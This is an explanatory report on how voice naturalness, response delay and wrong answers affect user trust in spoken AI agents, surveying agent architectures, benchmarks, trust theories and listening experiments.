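# Trust in spoken AI agents: the effects of voice naturalness, response delay and wrong answers

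## What trust in a spoken AI agent means and how such an agent works

A spoken AI agent is an AI system that holds a conversation by voice, with or without a body or a screen. These agents answer customer-service lines, take food orders, speak through robots and run inside phone apps. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

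Three properties of these agents may affect how much people trust them. Voice naturalness is how closely the synthetic speech resembles ordinary human speech in sound, rhythm and intonation. Response latency is the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the agent's answer. A hallucination is a fluent statement by an AI model that is false or has no basis in its sources. People may trust an agent more than its answers deserve because its voice is pleasant, or dismiss a correct answer because it came late or sounded robotic.

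### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

In this report, trust is a user's willingness to depend on the agent when they would lose something if it were wrong. This is close to how Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust between people in 1995, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor that party. The possible loss is essential to the definition, so asking an agent for a joke takes no trust.

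In *Trust in automation*, a review that covers autopilots, factory controllers and other machines, Lee and See (2004) define trust a little differently, as an attitude of expecting the machine to help with a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. They object to defining trust as a willingness, which is closer to an intention, because workload and self-confidence also affect what people intend to do. The objection is fair, but the distinction that matters most for spoken agents is between what users think and what they do, and both definitions keep the two separate.

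Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects the agent's answer. According to Lee and See, trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes rely on a machine they do not trust much because the alternatives are worse.

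Trustworthiness is how far an agent deserves trust, whatever its users think. Calibration is the match between a user's trust and how often the agent is right. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a faulty navigation system, which carried them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators distrusted and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

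A person's trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular tasks. Lee and See add "resolution", which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity", which is whether trust applies to particular functions of the machine. An agent might be excellent on opening hours and poor on drug interactions. A caller who trusts it moderately on both has about the right trust on average, but trusts it too little on opening hours and too much on drug interactions.

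A person can like an agent's voice, doubt its answer and still act on it. For example, a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure catches a cold late on a Sunday. She phones an agent to ask whether she can combine the tablets with a cold remedy, and a warm, unhurried voice tells her that she can. She likes the voice but doubts the answer, because she half remembers a warning on the packet. She takes both anyway because the pharmacy is closed and her head hurts.

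Her ease with the voice is affective trust, which rests on feeling comfortable with the agent or cared for by it. Her doubt is a lack of cognitive trust, which rests on judging the agent competent and reliable. She relied on the agent completely. Its trustworthiness can't be judged from this call, because it depends on how often the agent answers drug questions correctly. If it gets a third of them wrong, her doubt was sensible. If this was one of the wrong answers, she overrelied on the agent despite her doubt, because overreliance means accepting wrong answers. If the agent is right 99 times in 100, her doubt was mistaken and taking the medicines was reasonable.

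Researchers measure trust by questionnaire, by behaviour and by interview, and these methods can give different results. A rating scale about the conversation would show the woman's comfort, a record of her actions would show complete acceptance, and only an interview would reveal the closed pharmacy. Edwards and Sanoubari (2019), in *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research*, found little agreement on what trust in conversational agents is. Some users in the studies they reviewed worried about what happened to their data, and others about how well the assistant worked. Researchers have also used economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma to measure trust. Edwards and Sanoubari argue for combining several kinds of measure, including physiological ones such as heart rate. Many studies use the Godspeed questionnaire, a set of five rating scales for robots and agents: anthropomorphism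 (how human-like the agent seems), animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. The perceived safety scale rates how calm or anxious the user feels, not whether the agent's answers are safe to follow, and none of the five scales measures trust.

### Two ways to build a spoken agent

The older design, called a cascade, chains three programs together. A speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text, a large language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way, and the design remains common. LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, recommends it as the default for most agents in commercial use. OpenAI notes in its developer guide *Voice agents* that a cascade lets developers read the text between stages, run a policy check before the agent speaks, and replace one stage without changing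 the others.

In the newer design, a single model takes in and produces speech. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. An encoder converts the sound wave into a sequence of numerical vectors or discrete units from a learned codebook. An adapter converts that sequence into a form the language model can process, often shortening it because a second of speech contains far more samples than a sentence has words. The model then generates its output one unit at a time, adding each unit to the sequence before predicting the next. A decoder turns the output units into sound. Some models generate text alongside the speech.

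Single models are either turn-based or full-duplex. Turn-based models, such as ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, wait for the user to finish before they respond. Full-duplex models process incoming speech while they are speaking. OpenAI's GPT-Live, which has powered ChatGPT's voice feature since July 2026, is full-duplex and also sends difficult questions to a separate, stronger model while the conversation continues.

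A voice can sound unnatural for different reasons in the two designs. In a cascade, the synthesiser works from text, so it has to infer stress and intonation from the words. Some engineers give it the earlier dialogue to help, according to Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*. The caller's tone is also lost before the language model starts work. This can change the meaning, as in Arora and colleagues' example of sarcasm, where the tone may signal the opposite of the words. A single model can keep the acoustic information, though Xu and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee the model will use it correctly. When a single model sounds unnatural, the cause lies in the model and its decoder. OpenAI acknowledges, for instance, that GPT-Live may have a non-native accent in some languages.

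Delay often begins before the agent has started on an answer. Turn-based systems use a small program called a turn detector to judge whether the caller has finished speaking. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the agent cuts the caller off if the detector guesses too early and seems sluggish if it guesses too late. In a cascade, speech recognition, text generation and speech synthesis then run one after another, and each adds delay. A turn-based single model has fewer steps but still uses a detector. GPT-Live has no detector, and its long delays arise mainly when it calls the stronger model. It can talk while it waits, but Uberti and Malkani, engineers at OpenAI, concede that it "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response".

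This filler speech makes response latency harder to define. If an agent says "I'm checking" at once and gives the answer several seconds later, a study that measures the time to the first sound will record a short delay, even though the caller waited several seconds for the answer. OpenAI tells developers to time the acknowledgement and the answer separately. Network delay can also make a voice sound worse. When audio arrives late, the caller may hear a gap or distortion, and the transmission software sometimes stretches the sound to cover the gap and then plays it faster to catch up. Listeners may therefore rate a voice as unnatural because of the connection.

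The language model can produce false statements in either design. A cascade can also pass a recognition error through every later stage, but it leaves a written record that lets a developer see where the error occurred. Xu and colleagues note that a fluent wrong answer from a full-duplex model is harder to trace to a particular intermediate decision. When a voice model hands work to a second model, the second model may also be wrong, or the voice model may misreport what it received. OpenAI therefore advises developers testing a booking assistant to listen to the spoken confirmation and also check that the correct appointment is in the system.

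Cascades and live models also differ in their safeguards. A cascade can hold an answer back until it passes a check. A live model is already talking, so OpenAI monitors the conversation as it happens and can steer or interrupt the response, play a safety message, or end the call, according to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). These checks look for unsafe content, which many false statements don't contain.

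The cascade also makes experiments on trust easier to control, because a researcher can change the voice without changing the words, or add a pause without changing anything else. When one model produces words, tone and timing together, changing one may change the others, which makes it harder to tell which of them affected the user's trust.

### Hallucination and mishearing

An agent can give a wrong answer because it invented something or because it misheard the question. If the agent in the earlier example recognizes both medicines correctly but falsely tells the woman with the cold that they are safe together, the error is a hallucination. If speech recognition instead turns the name of her cold remedy into that of a harmless throat lozenge, the agent truthfully tells her that the lozenge is fine, but this doesn't answer her question about the cold remedy.

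She hears the same "yes" both times, and unless the agent repeats the names of the medicines, she can't tell which mistake it made. Spelling out the name would fix the second call, but only an outside source would help with the first. A developer with a cascade can check the transcript. A single model may not produce a transcript of what it heard the caller say, although some, such as the full-duplex model Moshi, produce a stream of text that gives a partial view.

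Mishearing does the most damage when a request depends on one word. Xu and colleagues observe that a wrong name or number can change what the agent does even if it recognises the rest of the sentence perfectly. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) give an example in *τ-Voice*, a test of voice agents on customer-service calls. A customer calls to change an account, but the agent gets the name wrong because of background noise and an unfamiliar accent, so the identity check fails. To recover, the agent has to ask for a spelling, transcribe the letters correctly through the same noise, and combine them with what the customer said earlier, and it can fail at any of these steps.

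Accent alone made a large difference to some of the agents that Ray and colleagues tested and almost none to others. xAI's agent lost 38 percent of the performance it had shown on clean audio, while Google's was nearly unaffected. An agent's trustworthiness therefore depends partly on the caller's accent, and the same level of trust can be reasonable for one caller but too high for another.

### What spoken agents can do in late 2026

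Spoken agents lagged far behind text-based ones in early 2026. In March 2026 Ray and colleagues reported results on 278 retail, airline and telecom service tasks with simulated callers. GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the tasks using text. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51 percent with clean audio, and 26 to 38 percent when the callers had varied accents, spoke over background noise and interrupted.

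Those numbers are out of date. By early December, the *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, listed the voice model Phonic 1.1 at 82.8 percent on the second version of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Live at 75.0 percent and OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 at 74.5 percent. The best agents now complete most of these calls, but the size of the gain is uncertain because scores from the two versions are not comparable, according to the firm's methodology page, *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*. Several models score above 99 percent on spoken reasoning questions.

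Agents can also work while they talk. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), gives the example of a customer who phones about an order and keeps chatting while the agent looks up the shipment. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1.1, the model the article describes, to outside developers on 19 November. The model has improved recognition of letters and numbers, which are often what an agent gets wrong when it mishears a request.

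Callers do not always prefer the agents that do the job best. Artificial Analysis (2026) pays testers to hold blind live conversations with voice agents, on errands such as booking a dentist appointment or ordering a takeaway, and records which agents they prefer and whether the task succeeds. In August it reported that the preferred agents tended to respond quickly and sound more natural. On the December leaderboard, the most preferred model, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed 74.1 percent of its tasks, while the slightly less popular Gemini 3.8 Live completed 94.6 percent. Because the testers were running set errands for pay, their preferences are better evidence of liking than of trust.

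## What theories of trust predict about voice, delay and error

Two theories offer rival explanations of why people trust machines. The first, which grew out of research on factories, cockpits and ships, treats trust mainly as a response to how well a machine does its job. The second holds that people respond to a talking machine much as they respond to a person. The theories lead to different predictions about the paid testers who preferred a quick, natural-sounding agent to one that completed more of their errands. Under the first theory, the testers should come to prefer the more capable agent once they have something to lose and can see which one gets things right, whereas under the second they might still prefer the more pleasant agent.

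### Trust as a judgement of the machine

The first theory starts from two papers by the psychologist Bonnie Muir, from 1987 and 1994. Her ideal was calibrated trust, according to *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019).

Research on couples suggested that people first find a partner predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in them. Muir expected trust in machines to grow in the same order, but her experiments with Neville Moray contradicted this. Operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with faith and judged its dependability and predictability later.

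Lee and See resolve the contradiction by treating the stages as three kinds of information, which people use in whatever order they get them. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. A first-time caller to a pharmacy's agent can guess its purpose from the pharmacy's name. She learns about its performance only when she can check an answer, and she may never learn about its process. According to Lee and See, trust that rests on purpose alone, as hers does, is more fragile than trust based on several kinds of information.

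People can decide how much to trust an agent by reasoning about this information, but Lee and See doubt that they often do. They can also judge the agent by the category it seems to belong to, as when a caller hears a calm, professional manner and trusts the agent as they would a nurse. A third basis is feeling, which in Lee and See's model influences reasoning more than reasoning influences feeling. Voice and delay can therefore affect trust even in a theory that centres on performance.

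Lee and See cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on their "real world feel", which included speed of response. In an experiment on speech interfaces, people trusted a system that used only synthetic speech more than one that mixed synthetic and human speech. So the theory predicts some gain in trust from a natural, consistent voice and some loss from delay. Lee and See regard the gain from the voice as a risk, because a human-sounding partner can raise expectations that the machine doesn't meet. They suggest that designers might use degrees of synthetic speech to help people calibrate their trust, much as a degraded image is a cue to be careful. An agent designed this way would sound less human when its answers were less reliable.

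The theory is most precise about errors. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee and Moray found that a first-order differential equation could describe how trust changed after a fault. The simplest equation of that type is

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

where T is trust now, T* is the level at which trust would settle if the machine went on performing as it does at present, and τ (tau) is a time constant. Trust moves fastest when the gap is widest, and after a time τ it has closed about 63 percent of the gap. A fault therefore has its largest effect at once and a smaller one for some time afterwards, and recovery is gradual too. Lee and Moray's equation accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

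In this research, small faults with unpredictable results reduced trust more than large, constant faults, which operators could learn to work around. Poor reliability at the start kept trust low even after the machine improved. Errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust more among drivers who knew the city than among drivers who didn't. Hallucinations are hard to predict, so they should damage trust, especially on the first few calls and among callers who know the subject.

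All of this assumes that the user notices the error. A plant operator can see that a pump has failed, but a false answer about two medicines sounds like a true one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what people learn from an assistant's record in typed conversations about science, logic and probability. When participants found out the right answer after each conversation, they accepted the advice of a consistently accurate assistant 67 percent of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, which callers often don't get, accuracy gave the assistant no advantage, and the wrong one persuaded people 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the accurate one.

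Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how rushed the person is. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, mainly from using it. People acquire little learned trust in a ten-minute laboratory session, so their ratings probably reflect disposition and first impressions. Voice is most likely to affect trust in such short sessions and should matter less after months of use.

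Lee and See describe a feedback loop between trust and use. People who distrust a machine stop using it, so they don't find out when it is reliable. People who trust it keep using it and may check it less. Two callers who start with almost the same opinion of a spoken agent can therefore diverge until one relies on it every week and the other never calls again. A pleasant voice could have a lasting effect on reliance by encouraging people to keep using the agent after the first call.

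### How much performance outweighs appearance

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled robot studies from 1996 to 2010. They separately estimated the effects on trust of a robot's performance, such as its reliability and false alarms, and its attributes, such as its personality, closeness to the user and human-likeness.

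In the studies that reported correlations, trust correlated with performance at r = 0.34 (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.43) and with attributes at r = 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15, which includes zero). Performance therefore accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in trust, and attributes for about 0.1 percent.

The gap is much narrower in the experiments, which Hancock and colleagues summarized using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Changing a robot's performance shifted trust by d = 0.71, based on only two studies, and changing its attributes shifted it by d = 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65), based on eight. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the better-performance group trusted the robot more than about 76 percent of the comparison group did. For attributes the figure is about 68 percent. Performance probably matters more,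 but attributes matter too. The popular claim that appearance hardly matters rests on the correlations, which are weaker evidence of cause than experiments are.

Hancock and colleagues left out automation that was not a robot, so a phone agent would not have qualified. It's also unclear how they would classify response delay, since a slow answer could count as poor performance or as a matter of manner. Almost all the studies measured trust only once, with a questionnaire after the interaction. Sampling error explained only 3 percent of the variation between studies in the correlation between trust and performance, so the average of 0.34 may hide large differences between robots or tasks.

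Ten years later, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021) updated the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots*. They still grouped influences on trust by whether they came from the person, the robot or the context, but identified more of them. In *Trust in AI*, a talk to the US National Academies the same year, Hancock (2021) called reliability "critical" to trust in AI but described the rigorous research on the subject as "threadbare". Hancock also warned that a model of what builds trust could be used to increase trust in malevolent systems.

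Some later work gives human-likeness more weight. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites a robot study by Natarajan and Gombolay in which anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. But a 2026 review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found mixed results. Several experiments detected no effect of human-like design on trust, or detected one only under certain conditions.

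### Trust as a response to a person

Clifford Nass and colleagues developed the rival theory, "computers are social actors", in the 1990s. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argue that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, meaning without deliberation. Users know that the computer is not a person, but a cue such as language or a voice triggers habits they formed with people.

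In the best-known experiment, which concerned politeness, participants worked with a computer and then answered questions about how well it had done. Those who answered on the same computer were kinder about it than those who answered on a different computer or on paper. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) describes other results from the same research group. People rated a computer more highly when the experimenters labelled it a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices.

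This theory predicts that a more natural voice will make people treat an agent more like a person. Whether they trust it more depends on what sort of person it resembles, since a smooth voice can remind a listener of a salesman. It also predicts that callers will interpret a pause as they would a person's, but a pause before "yes, you can take both" might suggest either careful thought or doubt. A wrong answer should reduce trust in the agent as much as it would in a human adviser. Because the theory leaves so much open, it is compatible with almost any result. Researchers who use it to predict higher trust must also assume that seeming like a person increases trust.

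The theory's findings have also not replicated consistently. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study directly and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may apply only to emergent technology. Haresamudram and colleagues cite earlier doubts from a 2001 paper on inconsistent replications with computers and a 2011 finding that people do not always treat even sociable robots as social actors.

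Defenders reply that the theory applies only when a machine gives social cues and appears to act for itself. A spoken agent meets both conditions more clearly than a desktop computer does. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* makes this case for chatbots, arguing that they are still emerging and give richer cues. But this is an expectation rather than a result like the failed replication. Spoken agents are also already so widely used that they may not count as emerging for much longer.

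*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes another proposed revision, in which people who often use such agents develop separate habits for dealing with them, and these gradually replace the habits carried over from dealing with people. These users would then interpret a pause based on their experience with machines. Someone used to smart speakers that go silent when they mishear might take a pause as a sign of failure, even if the same pause from a pharmacist would seem thoughtful.

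Lee and See take a position between the two theories. They argue that people may attribute motives to automation as it takes on human characteristics such as speech, even though machines have no intentions of their own. If they are right, the social theory should apply more strongly as voices become more natural.

### Human trust and technology trust

The two theories lead researchers to ask different questions. Studies of trust between people usually cover ability (whether the other person has the skills), benevolence (whether they mean well) and integrity (whether they keep to acceptable principles). Studies of trust in technology cover functionality, helpfulness and reliability. Haresamudram and colleagues treat the two sets as counterparts. A patient might ask whether a pharmacist knows about drug interactions, cares about her and is honest. She might ask whether a piece of software has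 a drug-interaction feature, gives her the help she needs and works the same way every time.

The difference matters most when an answer is false. Suppose the agent wrongly tells the woman with the cold that her two medicines are safe together, and she later finds out. If she thinks of the agent as a device, she will see a malfunction and rate its functionality or reliability lower. If she thinks of it as something like a person, she may also wonder whether it was bluffing, which concerns its integrity. Edwards and Sanoubari similarly distinguish mistrusting a robot because it seems faulty from mistrusting it because it seems to be deceiving people. A study that asks about only one kind of trust could miss some of the trust lost.

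It is uncertain whether people keep the two kinds of trust apart. Haresamudram and colleagues asked both sets of questions about a robot and a smart speaker, and found that the agents drew both kinds of trust, with no significant difference between them. People do seem to distinguish the parts of human trust. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) had 270 participants rate an AI assistant, and their answers on ability, benevolence and integrity formed separate factors. On an index of overlap where a value near 1 means that two scales measure the same thing, the highest value was 0.68, for ability and integrity, well below the study's limit of 0.90. These answers show that people don't treat the question of whether software means well as another way of asking about skill, but not whether they believe that software can mean well.

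Everett, Claessens and colleagues conclude in a review that trust in AI concerns morality as well as performance. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* divides trust into competence, meaning whether the AI does what its users need, and warmth, meaning whether it seems well-intentioned. Which matters more may depend on how human the agent seems. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes an experiment in which warmth produced more trust than competence in human-like chatbots, while the reverse was true for machine-like ones. If the same holds for speech, a natural voice would lead callers to give more weight to warmth relative to competence, even if their average trust stayed the same.

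### Eeriness, effort and forgiveness

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley. He suggested that people warm to a robot as it becomes more human-like, until it is almost human and its remaining flaws make it eerie. Liking then drops, and recovers only when the likeness is close to perfect. If the same is true of voices, callers might prefer a plainly synthetic voice to one that sounds almost human.

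The uncanny valley hypothesis concerns eeriness and liking, so it predicts lower trust only if discomfort reduces affective trust. Testing it takes at least three levels of naturalness, because two voices can't reveal a dip between them. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, looked for this pattern in pooled Godspeed ratings of robots. A common variant of the hypothesis attributes eeriness to mismatch, such as a human voice with mechanical timing. The lower trust in mixed human and synthetic speech fits this variant, but *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reports an experiment in which a mismatch between voice and appearance did not affect trusting behaviour.

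The effort heuristic is the habit of judging quality by the effort that seems to have gone into something. By this heuristic, a slow answer should seem more considered, which is the opposite of the prediction from the website survey, where speed added to credibility. Each could hold for a different kind of question. A caller who asks when the pharmacy closes has no reason to think the answer takes work, so a four-second wait looks like a fault. If she asks about two medicines, the same wait might suggest that the agent is checking. But she would have to attribute the wait to her question, and silence on a phone line could just as well mean a bad connection. An agent that says "I'm checking" makes the reason clear. However, much delay comes from turn detection or the network and has no bearing on accuracy, so it is not a good reason to trust the answer more.

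People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes tend to prefer human judgement, even when the algorithm does better on average. Dietvorst and colleagues described this algorithm aversion in 2015, and *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* calls it well documented. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they see an error as a defect, but expect other people to make occasional mistakes. Lee and See report some support from Dzindolet and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to reject automated aids than human ones, even though they said they preferred automated aids. If this explanation is right, a natural voice might reduce the loss of trust after an error by making the agent seem less like a machine.

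Other results count against the claim. Lee and See also describe a study by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator and others to an automatic controller, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. When its performance declined, trust fell quickly in both groups. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in which people rely too heavily on a machine's advice.

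Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones and found that participants followed the AI 83 percent of the time and the humans 65 percent. The AI advisers also gained more from a good record. This second result is weaker evidence against algorithm aversion than it looks, because the good record was fully accurate and the other was half-accurate, so a larger gain from the first is also a larger loss from the second. The human advisers were also other participants, who may have argued less well. The experiments are stronger evidence against the idea that people start out wary of AI, because reliance was high in the early conversations and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors.

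### The predictions compared

Most of these ideas are older than today's spoken agents, so many entries in the table are inferences from the general theory. The last row shows where the predictions conflict.

| Theory | More natural voice | Longer delay | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation | Some rise in trust, mostly early on; worse calibration if accuracy stays the same | Fall in trust | Sharp fall if the user notices the error; no fall otherwise |
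| Computers as social actors | More social treatment; trust rises if the voice suggests a trustworthy person | Rise or fall, depending on whether the pause suggests thought or doubt | Same fall as for a human adviser |
| Human trust and technology trust | Benevolence and integrity matter more; overall trust may not change | Lower reliability for a machine-like agent; possible doubts about ability for a human-like one | Looks like a malfunction in a machine-like agent; may also look dishonest in a human-like one |
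| Uncanny valley | Fall as the voice becomes almost human, then recovery | No direct prediction, though odd timing may add to eeriness | No prediction |
| Effort heuristic | No prediction | Rise, if the user thinks the agent is working on a hard question | A slow false answer may be more convincing than a quick one |
| Algorithm aversion | Smaller penalty for errors, if the agent seems less like a machine | No prediction | Larger fall than for a human adviser |
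| **Conflict** | **Yes:** the uncanny valley predicts a fall where trust in automation predicts a rise | **Yes:** the effort heuristic predicts a rise where trust in automation predicts a fall | **Yes:** algorithm aversion predicts a larger fall than for a human adviser, and the social theory an equal one |

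## Experiments on how natural the voice sounds

In older experiments, listeners rated human voices as more trustworthy than robotic ones. That finding is less useful now that many synthetic voices no longer sound robotic. Recent experiments suggest that people may prefer to talk to a voice they find less human, and may rate a good synthetic voice as more trustworthy than an ordinary human one. Nearly all of this evidence consists of ratings, and very little shows whether people act on what a voice tells them.

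### What makes speech sound natural

In *The Human Takes It All*, Kühne and colleagues (2020) asked 95 adults why some recorded voices sounded human and others didn't. The listeners mentioned odd pauses, flat or misplaced emphasis, a metallic sound and a lack of feeling. They also mentioned bodily sounds, such as an intake of breath or a mouth opening before a sentence.

Much of what listeners noticed is prosody, which is the pitch, timing and emphasis of speech. Pitch depends on how many times a second the vocal folds vibrate, and a voice whose pitch hardly changes sounds flat. Speaking rate is the number of syllables per second. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) also count pauses of at least a fifth of a second, and separate pauses between clauses from pauses within them.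 "You can take both, but wait four hours" sounds normal with a pause after the comma and strange with one after "take". Speakers also tend to stretch the last sounds before a pause.

Voice quality is the texture of the sound. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, describe several ways to measure it. Jitter is the tiny variation in pitch from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer is the equivalent variation in loudness. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular part of the sound with the noise, which may come from breath, strain or a poor recording. A perfectly regular voice may not sound the most natural, since some of Kühne and colleagues' listeners complained that the synthetic voices were "too perfect".

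The simplest listening test plays a clip and asks for a rating. Kühne and colleagues took many of their questions from standard questionnaires for synthetic speech, including "Did the voice sound natural?", which listeners answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Another kind of test plays two voices speaking the same words and asks which sounds more like a real person. Researchers can turn these choices into a score for each voice with the Bradley–Terry model:

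P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the strengths of voices A and B. If the strengths are equal, listeners choose each voice half the time. If A is stronger by 1, they choose it about 73 percent of the time.

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so developers often use programs that predict listeners' ratings. Girard and colleagues tried three of these programs on customer-service speech. Listeners were less likely to pick a clip as the more human one if UTMOS or UTMOSv2 gave it a higher score, and NISQA's scores had no detectable relation to their choices. All three programs rated human actors below every synthetic system, although listeners found the actors the most human. An experimenter who used such scores to choose a "natural" and an "unnatural" voice could label them the wrong way round.

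### Human voices against robotic ones

Kühne and colleagues compared a woman's voice with two synthetic ones, IBM's Watson and the voice of the humanoid robot Sophia. Each voice spoke the same five lines, taken from interviews with Sophia and lasting about six seconds on average. Listeners rated the human voice most trustworthy. They also found it easier to understand, more pleasant, more confident and more enthusiastic, so it's unclear which of these qualities made it seem trustworthy.

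The more human a synthetic voice seemed to listeners, the less eerie they found the speaker, and human-likeness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in eeriness. The uncanny valley hypothesis predicts the opposite for voices that are almost human, but the two voices tested were well short of that. Listeners rated both about 3 out of 7 for human-likeness, and the valley should lie in the upper half of the scale.

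Earlier experiments also favoured human voices, though the quality of the synthetic voice seems to have mattered. In a 2017 experiment described by Kühne and colleagues, Craig and Schroeder found that students rated a virtual tutor as more credible with a human voice or an improved synthetic voice than with an older robotic one. This suggests that the older voices lost credibility because they were poor, not simply because they were artificial. In 2001 Gong and Lai found that people felt more comfortable with a mixture of human and synthetic speech than with synthetic speech alone. Lee and See cited the opposite result for trust, so people may find a mixture more comfortable without trusting it more.

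Torre and colleagues (2018) used an investment game, which measures people's behaviour as well as what they say. Players trusted a robot with a synthetic voice more than one with a human voice when the robot behaved generously, but the reverse was true when it behaved meanly. This fits the idea that a human-sounding agent loses less trust when it lets people down.

Across pooled studies of human-like design in general, the gain in trust is small on average and varies widely. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues as evidence that people trust human-like agents more. In pooled data on service robots, also from 2021 and covering 2,365 people, the correlation between how human a robot seemed and how much people trusted it was 0.19 (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.38). The true correlation probably ranged from about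 −0.40 to 0.78 between settings, so in some of them people trusted the more human-like robots less. Human-likeness was much more strongly correlated with how intelligent (0.54) and likeable (0.53) the robot seemed. How human a robot seemed was moderately correlated with its voice (0.33) and more strongly with its display of emotion (0.69).

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust. Only two used voice-only agents, and most of the robots studied had bodies and faces, so the results may not apply to a voice on the phone. In 42 of the 53 studies, participants judged material such as images, videos or transcripts without interacting with the agent. Forty-six studies relied entirely on what participants said about their trust or intentions. None measured trust through behaviour in a live interaction.

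Of the 41 studies that tested whether the uncanny valley affects trust, 17 reported a direct effect, 24 reported an effect that was indirect or depended on other conditions, and 10 reported none. Some studies fall into two groups. Alipour and colleagues regard a 2016 experiment by Mathur and Reichling as perhaps the strongest evidence of a direct effect. Participants saw robot faces and decided how much of 100 dollars in virtual money to entrust to each robot. They entrusted less to the faces in the uncanny valley. The experiment used still pictures without sound, so it did not test the effect of voice.

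Even for robots, there is little evidence about the most human-like designs. Mara and colleagues pooled 131 evaluations from 49 studies, but very few of the robots were human-like enough to show whether people like robots less near the top of the human-likeness scale.

### Adding a voice to text

In a 2014 experiment by Waytz and colleagues, which Cohn and colleagues describe, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice than when it had neither. The name may have contributed to the added trust. Cohn and colleagues changed the voice and the wording separately, and used a synthetic voice.

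In one experiment, 2,165 American adults used a simulated chatbot. They clicked to ask 20 prepared questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking, and everyone received the same information after a two-second wait. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

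| What participants rated | Effect of adding a voice | Effect of saying "I" |
|---|---|---|
| How human the system seemed | Higher | No difference detected |
| Overall trustworthiness of the system | No difference detected | No difference detected |
| Accuracy of each answer | Higher overall; more so for health, less so for medications and careers | No overall difference; higher for medications, lower for careers |
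| Risk if the answer were wrong | No difference detected | No overall difference; lower for medications, higher for careers |
| Whether they would check the answer elsewhere | No overall difference | No overall difference; more checking of travel answers when combined with the voice |

Participants who heard the voice thought the answers were more accurate, but they didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall and were no less likely to say they would check its answers. The question about checking comes closest to measuring reliance, though it measures only what people intend to do. Whether the voice seems to increase trust therefore depends on which of these questions researchers use to measure it.

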